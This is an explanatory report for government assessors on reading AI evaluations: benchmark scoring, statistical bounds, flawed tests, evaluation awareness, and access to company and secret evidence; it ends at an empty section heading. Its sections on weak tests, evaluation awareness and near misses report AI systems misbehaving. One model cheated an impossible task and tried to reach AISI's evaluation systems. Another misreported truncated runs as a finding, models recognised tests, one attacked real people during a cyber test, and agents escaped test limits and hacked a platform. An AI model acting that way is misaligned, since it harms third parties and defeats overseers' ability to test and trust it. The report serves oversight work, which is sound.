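Evaluations are usually the best evidence a government can get on whether an AI model has a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

Most results come as percentages, which look easier to interpret than they are. On one benchmark from November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 98% and 92%. Both figures are correct but measure different things, and a reader who doesn't know what each measures can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

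### What each kind of test supports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give different models the same test. An AI agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Four kinds of test matter most for a risk assessment.

| Kind of test | What testers do | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Ask questions with known answers | The model has information that someone could misuse | Whether anyone could act on the information, or find it as easily elsewhere |
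| Long agent task | Have the model do a whole job, such as breaking into a simulated network | The model can carry out that part of an attack | Whether it would succeed against real defenders |
| Adversarial test | Try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse | An attacker can get the capability despite the safeguards | If the testers fail, whether more skilled or patient attackers would succeed |
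| Test of behaviour | Put the model in a realistic situation and watch what it does unasked | The model might do harm without an attacker | Whether it acts the same way outside tests |

Long agent tasks are generally better evidence about attacks than short ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on both. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve protected data from a computer system, and in a multi-step simulation, it has to link many such actions into one attack. AISI found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. The simulation result matters more for a water company, because a real intruder also has to complete a series of steps and can fail at any of them.

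Tests of behaviour need a different chain of claims, because there is no attacker. The assessor must ask whether the model could do harm, whether it would, and whether anyone would stop it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* updates the method for newer models. These tests provide evidence on whether a model would do harm, and a model that passes them may still be capable of sabotage.

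### From a threat to a score

A test provides evidence about a risk only if someone first writes down the claim it should check. Testers can confirm or refute a specific claim, such as "A model that anyone can download can take control of a simulated water plant within two days, without human help", but "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test.

One recent benchmark was motivated by the more ordinary worry that organisations will rely on AI for simple work and it will make elementary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and ran the test in enough detail to show how much depends on the testers' choices.

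Testers first have to choose the tasks. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants with different names or layouts but the same logic, and grouped the questions into families. People could solve the original question in 251 of these families, but an audit removed 115 of them for ambiguous wording, wrong official answers and similar faults. That left 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Since the audit removed nearly half of the families that had seemed sound, an assessor should be wary of any benchmark whose makers report no such audit.

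Testers should then give the model the tools and effort that the person posing the threat would have. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools because they wanted to measure the model alone. A government would learn very little from a hacking test with no tools, since real attackers use them. Effort can matter just as much. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On the exam's strictest measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on low effort and 68% on its highest setting.

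Testers can also cut a model off too early. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an example in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, to run a small experiment on other models. It set the other models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading a results table could also mistake cut-off runs for a lack of ability, because a run that hit a limit often looks identical to one that gave a wrong answer.

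A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks. Four people answered each original question in the exam with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, which matched the models' conditions. On the questions in the final version, individuals were right 91% of the time. The people chosen for a baseline should fit the threat. A claim about helping amateurs make a weapon should be tested against amateurs, because a model that scores lower than a professor of virology may still know far more than they do.

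Next come repeated trials, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times per model. Their single-try score is the share of attempts that were correct. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets every answer right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times, which makes 16 attempts. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

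C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Multiplying this figure across the four questions gives the score for the family. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 attempts at a family. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. For the question with the mistake, the formula gives 5/15, so the family's strict score is only 33%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure, which counts a question only if all 16 attempts are right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The strict score can't be worked out from the single-try score alone, because it also depends on how errors are spread across questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 attempts right on only about 70% of questions. It did better because its errors clustered on a few questions.

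The threat determines which score matters. Google's small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 69% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right 84% of the time, but its strict score was 19%. An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and try again needs only one success, so the 84% is closest to what the attacker would get. Poor consistency alone is therefore no reassurance about attackers. A hospital that uses the model to read labels needs it to be right every time, so the 19% is more relevant there.

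Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Kelly and colleagues used another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the grader. They then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them as possibly right. They counted refusals as failures because they thought a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of attempts, but this lowered its strict score by 4.4 percentage points. The same rule would need more care in a test of dangerous knowledge, where a refusal shows that a safeguard worked but not whether the model knows the answer.

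The last step is to report the uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score has a margin of 4.3 points either way, and second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol's 86.9% has a margin of 5.2, so the ranges overlap and the order of the top two is less certain than their ranking suggests. Kelly and colleagues calculated the margins by resampling whole families of questions, because four similar questions carry less information than four unrelated ones. The margins cover chance variation in the questions, but not the possibility that a hospital's work looks nothing like the exam.

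The exam contains only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so its failure rates should be higher than those on ordinary simple tasks. A reader without AI training could easily miss this and take 92.4% to mean that the best model gets 7.6% of simple jobs wrong. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI at easy work, because nobody asked the people to answer the same question repeatedly, and on single tries the best models scored higher than the average person.

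### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers run a model 300 times in situations where it could misbehave, and it never does. Reporting a failure rate of zero could still be a mistake, because a model that misbehaves once in every 200 runs, on average, would have about a 22% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

To find how high the true rate could plausibly be, call it *p*. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that 300 independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

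(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer (3/300, or 1%). It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If the system's true failure rate were above 1%, 300 runs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower than 1%, but 300 runs are too few to show that. A 1% rate would be far too high for many purposes, since a service that handles a million such situations a day would fail 10,000 times daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. Testing alone therefore cannot show that the risk of a rare catastrophe is small enough.

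The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each ten times, and the model does much the same thing every time, they effectively have about 30 trials and an upper bound of about 10%. Failures can also cluster on particular questions. In one family of spatial puzzles in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. Testers therefore usually learn more from new scenarios than from extra repeats of old ones. This clustering is also a reason for caution about using one AI model to check another, since both may fail on the same case.

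The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. From three hundred clean runs in English without internet access, an assessor can learn little about how a model behaves in Welsh with a web browser. The assessor can learn even less about adversarial use, because attackers don't pick situations at random. They search for a phrasing that gets past a safeguard and then reuse it. Adversarial testers should therefore report how skilled they were, how long they tried and what they knew about the safeguards, because the number of failed attempts means little on its own.

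### When a low score reflects a weak test

A model can get a low score because it lacks the skill being tested or because the test measures that skill badly. In an extreme case, AISI's testers accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This caused no damage but triggered a security alert. A reader who saw only the score would take the failure as a sign of limited skill, but the record of what the model did is much more informative and more worrying.

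The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had subtler faults. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

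Memorized solutions raise the score by giving a model credit for skill it may not have, while faulty tests lower it by rejecting fixes that work. An assessor can't correct the score without knowing the size of both effects, which probably differ between models. Readers without a technical background may not realize that a test built from real problems and marked by a computer can still give wrong results. The computer applies the same rule to every model, but the rule was sometimes wrong. OpenAI's criticism was that the score no longer measured how well AI models program, so the benchmark's retirement isn't evidence that they can't.

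Test makers sometimes design a test so that current models will score low. Humanity's Last Exam, a different benchmark despite the similar name, has 2,500 expert questions in fields from mathematics to the humanities. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The first models to take the finished exam were therefore bound to do badly. Their scores largely reflected how the makers had chosen the questions, though some readers may have taken them as a measure of how far AI was from human expertise.

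Faults like these seem to be common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced new benchmark reviews by the research group Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*. The reviewers approved one benchmark, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because they had too little information. The sample is small, and Epoch AI may not have picked the benchmarks at random, but the results suggest that an assessor should not assume a well-known test is sound.

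### When a high score does not mean harm

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. The next model can't score higher, so a chart of results would go flat while capability kept growing. Testers then move to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again. An official who compares 100% on the old test with 40% on the new one might think that AI has got worse.

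A score of 100% on a hacking test supports only the capability link in the chain of risk. It doesn't show that the model can break into any system, or that more break-ins will follow. The score can even overstate capability, because test tasks often leave out whatever makes the real job slow. They have a clear goal and a definite end, and the tester knows that a solution exists. A criminal inside a company's network has none of these advantages and also has to avoid detection.

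Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of what the graders looked for, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

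The average of 65% is the share of points the models earned, not the share of the job that AI can now do. After an earlier round in October, Hong and colleagues explained that the points a model earns may be the easy ones, and that every piece of work in that round would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. They also removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the average stays low however fast the models improve. The finding that none of six models met the standard therefore applies only to the tasks that remain.

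The opposite misreading is more dangerous in a risk assessment. A model that can't write a publishable research article may still be able to do serious harm, because many harmful jobs don't need professional quality. A clumsy scam email makes money if one recipient in a thousand believes it. Before treating Epoch AI's results as reassuring, an assessor should ask what quality of work the harm requires. The tasks also come from one research organisation, so they are better evidence about research and analysis than about, say, accountancy or cyberattacks.

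An index that combines many benchmarks into one number can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. For a government worried about AI-written malware, the software engineering score is more useful than the overall index, and tests of actual hacking are more useful still.

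### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act similarly in real use, but models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's written reasoning, or it may be visible only when researchers examine the model's internal workings.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem to be the only model that does this, since the same news report describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

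The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model only pretended to behave well, because the model may decide that it isn't in a test, or decide that it is and act no differently. The figure also describes only one set of test scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the model has such thoughts when it helps someone with a spreadsheet. Good behaviour in that test is still weaker evidence than it looks, because there were very few runs in which the idea of a test did not come up.

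Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaved well in all 300 runs of a test, but wrote in 288 of them (96%) that it might be in an evaluation. If an assessor trusts only the other 12 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 22%. Discarding the 288 runs completely is the most pessimistic way to treat them, but the bound could still be too low, because the model may have recognised the test in some of the 12 runs without writing it down.

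*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. Researchers used a different method to get this figure. They looked inside the model during an automated audit and counted the transcripts in which it treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. An assessment that presented the 43% and the 96% as rival estimates would be comparing different things, because a model can think about something without acting on it, and the two tests used different situations.

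cheema's main complaint was that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how test recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is a good one, because this effect is what an assessor most needs to know. If the model behaves identically whether or not it suspects a test, even 96% is harmless. One way to find out is to run the same scenarios with and without the clues that give the test away, then compare the results. It isn't a perfect method, since nobody can be sure of having removed every clue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes among the limits of its own analysis.

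If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good results are weakened as evidence more than its bad ones. An incident from July 2026 illustrates this. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the protections against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

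In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

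Mythos 5 attacked people a fifth of the time in this test, but that rate does not describe general use, because most users have neither those settings nor that task. The result still matters even though the model thought it was in a simulation, because in the original incident that belief was false and the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, and the incident strongly supports their advice. It also shows that a model's correct answer on a questionnaire about whether an action would do harm is poor evidence that the model will avoid the action.

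### What to state about every test

A government AI risk assessment should give at least the following details for each test it cites. Most fit in a footnote or a row of an annex.

- **Model and date:** the exact version, when the test took place, and whether the model was public or a pre-release version. Names alone aren't reliable. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their exam, Google had begun to redirect requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a newer model, so a tester who asked for the old one would have got results for its successor.
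- **Tester:** who ran the test, who paid for it, and what access the developer gave them.
- **Claim:** which link in the chain of risk the test supports.
- **Tasks:** how many there were, how the testers chose and checked them, and whether the model could have seen them in training.
- **Conditions:** tools, internet access, reasoning effort, limits on time and output, and which safeguards were on.
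- **Human baseline:** who took the test, how many people there were, and what help they had. If there was no baseline, the assessment should say so.
- **Trials:** the number of runs and the number of different situations, since 300 runs of 30 scenarios are not 300 independent trials.
- **Scoring:** what counted as success, who or what did the grading, and how the testers treated refusals and runs that crashed.
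- **Result:** the score with its margin of error, and whether it describes single tries, at least one success, or success every time.
- **Test recognition and cheating:** how the testers looked for each, and how often they found it.

The date of an index score matters, even when the score seems settled. Lee reported a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart reported 166 for the same model in October 2026. The scores probably differ because Epoch AI recalculates its index as new results come in. Two government reports could therefore quote the index accurately on different dates and give different scores for the same model.

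Some of these details will often be missing, especially for tests that companies run on their own models. Assessors should write "not stated" for each missing detail instead of leaving a blank, which looks like their own oversight. Readers can then see that the testers didn't disclose the information, and officials know what to ask for.

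## Using evidence held by companies and security agencies

When a published test leaves out important details, the developer can often supply them. Developers also hold evidence that outsiders cannot see, so a government that relies on published material will be out of date about what models can do and poorly informed about how criminals use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more and outsiders check what they disclose.

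| Evidence | What it could tell an assessor | Why a company might keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What attackers may be able to use in a few months | Rivals could copy them, and thieves would have them before defenders do |
| Internal test results, including abandoned tests | Whether the published scores are typical or the best of many | Some results show exactly which step of a dangerous task a model helps with |
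| Training methods and data | Whether a model saw the test questions in training | They are among the company's most valuable trade secrets |
| Misuse logs | How often people try to do harm with a model, and how far they get | Logs contain customers' private conversations and show criminals how the company detects them |
| Near misses | Which safeguards failed without causing harm | Disclosure may bring lawsuits and help attackers |

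These are mostly good reasons. A full record of how someone nearly got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent could be almost as dangerous as the explanation itself. But the reasons are much stronger for withholding details from the public than from a few government scientists with security clearance.

Near misses are probably the hardest of these for a government to learn about. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past their test limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the minister told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases in which agents they were running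 went beyond what was intended (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Hugging Face could have complained about the attack, but if an agent escapes and damages nothing, the public may never hear of it.

### Voluntary agreement

AISI has to ask companies for access to their unreleased models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share them, but also credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Voluntary access is quick to arrange, and the company's engineers have some reason to help the testers get the best performance out of the model.

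The main weakness is that the company or its own government can end the arrangement. Developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to give the institute early access to their models, but by 2024 a committee of MPs had found that the institute could not get some of them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in government software, because officials would want to fix those flaws before anyone else could look for them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute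 tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. But the request may not explain every gap in AISI's access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

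A 17-day gap makes little difference to an annual risk assessment, but it matters more if a company releases a model during those days, because British testers then get the model no earlier than British criminals do.

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill might also soften their findings to keep it. There is no sign of this in AISI's work on the July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people, since AISI published results that were embarrassing for both Anthropic and itself. An assessor should still ask whether the developer saw a test report before publication and what changes it requested.

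### The American framework that nobody outside can read

The United States also has a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. However, the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

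Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) writes for the organisation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that the law exempted all of them from release. The list that came with the letter, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under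 exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within government.

The government may well have good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. If the framework names the systems that testers use as targets, for example, publishing it could help an adversary. But that reasoning probably doesn't apply to every sentence. Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the framework rests on, and it isn't obvious that either answer needs to be secret.

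An assessor who reads that a model "went through the federal framework" can't tell who tested it, for how long, or what result would have delayed its release. The statement is evidence that some kind of review took place, but not that the model is safe.

It is also doubtful how voluntary the arrangement is. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Companies that have seen this will probably cooperate, but they may also become more careful about what they write down.

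### Legal power

A law can require a company to give access that it would rather not give. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, and mandatory incident reporting. The committee praises AISI's work but notes that AISI is not a regulator. It writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

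The most serious of these problems would arise if AISI concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed. The developer could release the model anyway, because the government also lacks the power to halt deployment.

The committee recognises that British law has limited reach, since firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then decide not to sell there. The September episode suggests that the US government could also ask American companies not to comply. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a government can test them without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall them.

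Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act already allow the European Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear how far the Commission can examine models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

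Legal powers have drawbacks even when they work. A company compelled by law tends to answer through lawyers and hand over only what the law specifies. Legislators also have to specify it years in advance, while the important tests change every few months. It is probably best to keep the cooperative arrangement for everyday work and use the legal power only when a company refuses.

Access is of little use without people who can check the claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help write requirements for private testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. This would add capacity that a small institute lacks, though ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate. If developers choose and pay the firms that judge them, it would also create a conflict of interest, as in financial auditing. One solution is for the government to assign the firm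 and bill the developer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbor" to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from retaliation, such as lawsuits.

### Staff inside a company

A government can also place its own staff in a company, as is common in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and limits how many years they can stay at one site, so that they don't become too close to the operator.

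An inspector at an AI company could see things that never reach a report, such as a test the developer dropped after a bad result or an argument over whether a safeguard was ready. The inspector could also compare published figures with the raw logs, one of the quickest ways to verify a claim. However, governments would need to find people who understand frontier models and will accept a public salary. Companies would also worry, with some justification, that an inspector might later take their methods to a rival.

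Two government scientists would learn a good deal by spending two weeks reading the logs behind a developer's main safety claims. Most of the developer's objections would be weaker against such a short, narrow visit than against a permanent inspector, which a national assessment does not need.

### Whistleblower testimony

Employees know things that companies do not record. A former tester may be the only person willing to say that managers shortened a safety review to meet a launch date. But former employees saw only part of the company, their knowledge goes out of date within months, and some left because they disagreed with its direction. Speaking out may also end their careers, and *Guardrails for growth* lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identifies.

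On 13 October 2026, the same committee tested this evidence in a useful way. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session. The companies had little time to prepare a denial, and members of parliament could compare the two accounts while both were fresh.

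A hearing like this can show where two accounts conflict but often can't settle which is right. To settle that, the assessor needs details such as the date, the model version, the title of the document, and who else was in the room. The government can then ask the company for the document. It also helps to separate what witnesses saw from what they expect. "My team had four days to test the model" is first-hand evidence, while "This company will cause a catastrophe" is a forecast, even if the witness works there. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the session as "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead", which emphasizes the forecasts.

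### Whether government testers are independent

Government testers can come under political pressure too. In the United States, the testing office is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

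The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement, it cited Trump's AI task force and the risk report from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI).

Earlier reporting makes the account more credible. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that in October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had, about six months earlier, invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. These sources were serving officials, while the Associated Press's were former officials, so the two groups probably did not share a motive.

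Collin Burns lost his job as the centre's director in April, within days of starting, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask about the centre's lack of leadership and its refusal to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese models.

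Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about money has some merit, because CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISSI result. For an assessor, the halt in publication is the more immediate problem. If an office publishes only some of its findings and outsiders don't know how it chooses them, the lack of a warning about a model is no evidence that the model is safe. The White House's own risk report may also draw on CAISSI's tests, in which case it would not independently confirm them.

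Some protections are easy to put in place. The office can publish a list of the models it has tested, even when the results are secret. Its charter can set a deadline for releasing a summary and require a written reason for any delay. A director with a fixed term is harder to remove over an unwelcome finding. AISI is also part of a government, so a British assessment should address the same questions about it.

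### Reading a system card

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes how the developer tested the model and what safeguards it added. It is often the only detailed evidence available on release day. It usually mixes measurements with the developer's opinion of them, so an assessor needs to separate the two.

Suppose a card states that a model broke into a simulated company network in 14 of 40 attempts, that this is below the developer's 40% threshold for "high" cyber risk, and that the model is therefore safe to release with ordinary safeguards. The 14 successes are a measurement. The threshold is company policy, and another company might have set it at 20%. "Safe to release" is a judgement by an organisation that wants to sell the model. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of official definitions of acceptable risk as its first gap. Without such definitions,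 the developer's threshold may be the only one available.

The measurement is also imprecise. Fourteen successes in 40 attempts is 35%, but if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%, so the true rate could easily be above the threshold.

The next step is to seek replication. Suppose a government team repeats the test on the same version of the model and gets 20 successes in 40, or 50%. This doesn't prove the company wrong, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if both teams were measuring the same thing. But if nothing in the set-up differed, the assessor can pool the results to get 34 successes in 80, or 42.5%. The best estimate is now above the company's threshold, although neither team made a mistake.

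A good replication repeats some of the developer's tasks, which can reveal errors and selective reporting, and adds new ones to test whether the result holds more widely. The assessor should also ask how many tests the developer ran but left out of the card. If nobody outside the company has repeated a measurement, the assessment can still use it, with a label such as "measured by the developer, not replicated".

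### Citing secret and anonymous sources

Intelligence agencies have strong reasons for secrecy. If an agency reveals that it knows which AI model a criminal group uses, the group may work out how the agency found out, then change its methods or kill an informant. Agencies also receive information from companies and allies that would stop sharing it if they expected to read it in a public report.

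An assessor can protect all of this and still give readers something to judge. Compare two ways of writing the same invented finding:

- "Intelligence indicates that criminals are using AI to write malware."
- "Technical evidence from four attacks in 2026 shows that criminals used AI to write malware. Two teams examined it separately. Public evidence alone would support this finding for one of the attacks."

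The longer version is a short unclassified statement of method that describes the type, age and amount of the evidence and how analysts checked it, without identifying a source. Its last sentence is particularly useful to readers who distrust the agency, because they can see how much of the finding remains without the secret material.

As a further check, two or three scientists from outside the agency can be given security clearance to read the secret evidence and publish a signed statement on whether it supports the wording of the public report. Readers still have to trust these reviewers, and the agency usually decides who gets clearance, so the reviewers should be free to publish a dissent. Because clearance can take months, a government should start the process when it commissions the assessment.

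Another model is the Vaughn index that the government gave Protect Democracy in the American lawsuit. This list describes each withheld document without revealing its contents. An assessment could have a similar annex that gives the date, length and type of each secret source, and the finding that depends on it.

Anonymous witnesses need similar treatment. The Associated Press said how many sources it had, that they were former officials who knew of the ongoing conversations, and why they wanted anonymity. It did not say whether they had learned of the arrangement separately or from the same colleague, which an assessor should find out. Someone on the assessment team should know each witness's identity and check that the person held the job they claim to have held. Repetition can also make thin sourcing look stronger than it is. Reuters' October story relays The Information's reporting, so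 an assessor who cites both should count them as one report.

Sometimes an agency will allow neither a statement of method nor an outside reviewer. The assessor can then report the claim as the agency's view, but should not present it as an established finding.

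## Gathering evidence from trials, statistics and incidents

To learn what changes when students, employers or criminals start using AI, governments can use experiments with volunteers, national statistics and incident records. Company records and intelligence contain little about this. An experiment can isolate the effect of AI, but only in a small and artificial setting. Statistics and incident records describe real life, but AI's effect is harder to isolate there because many other things changed at the same time.

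### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

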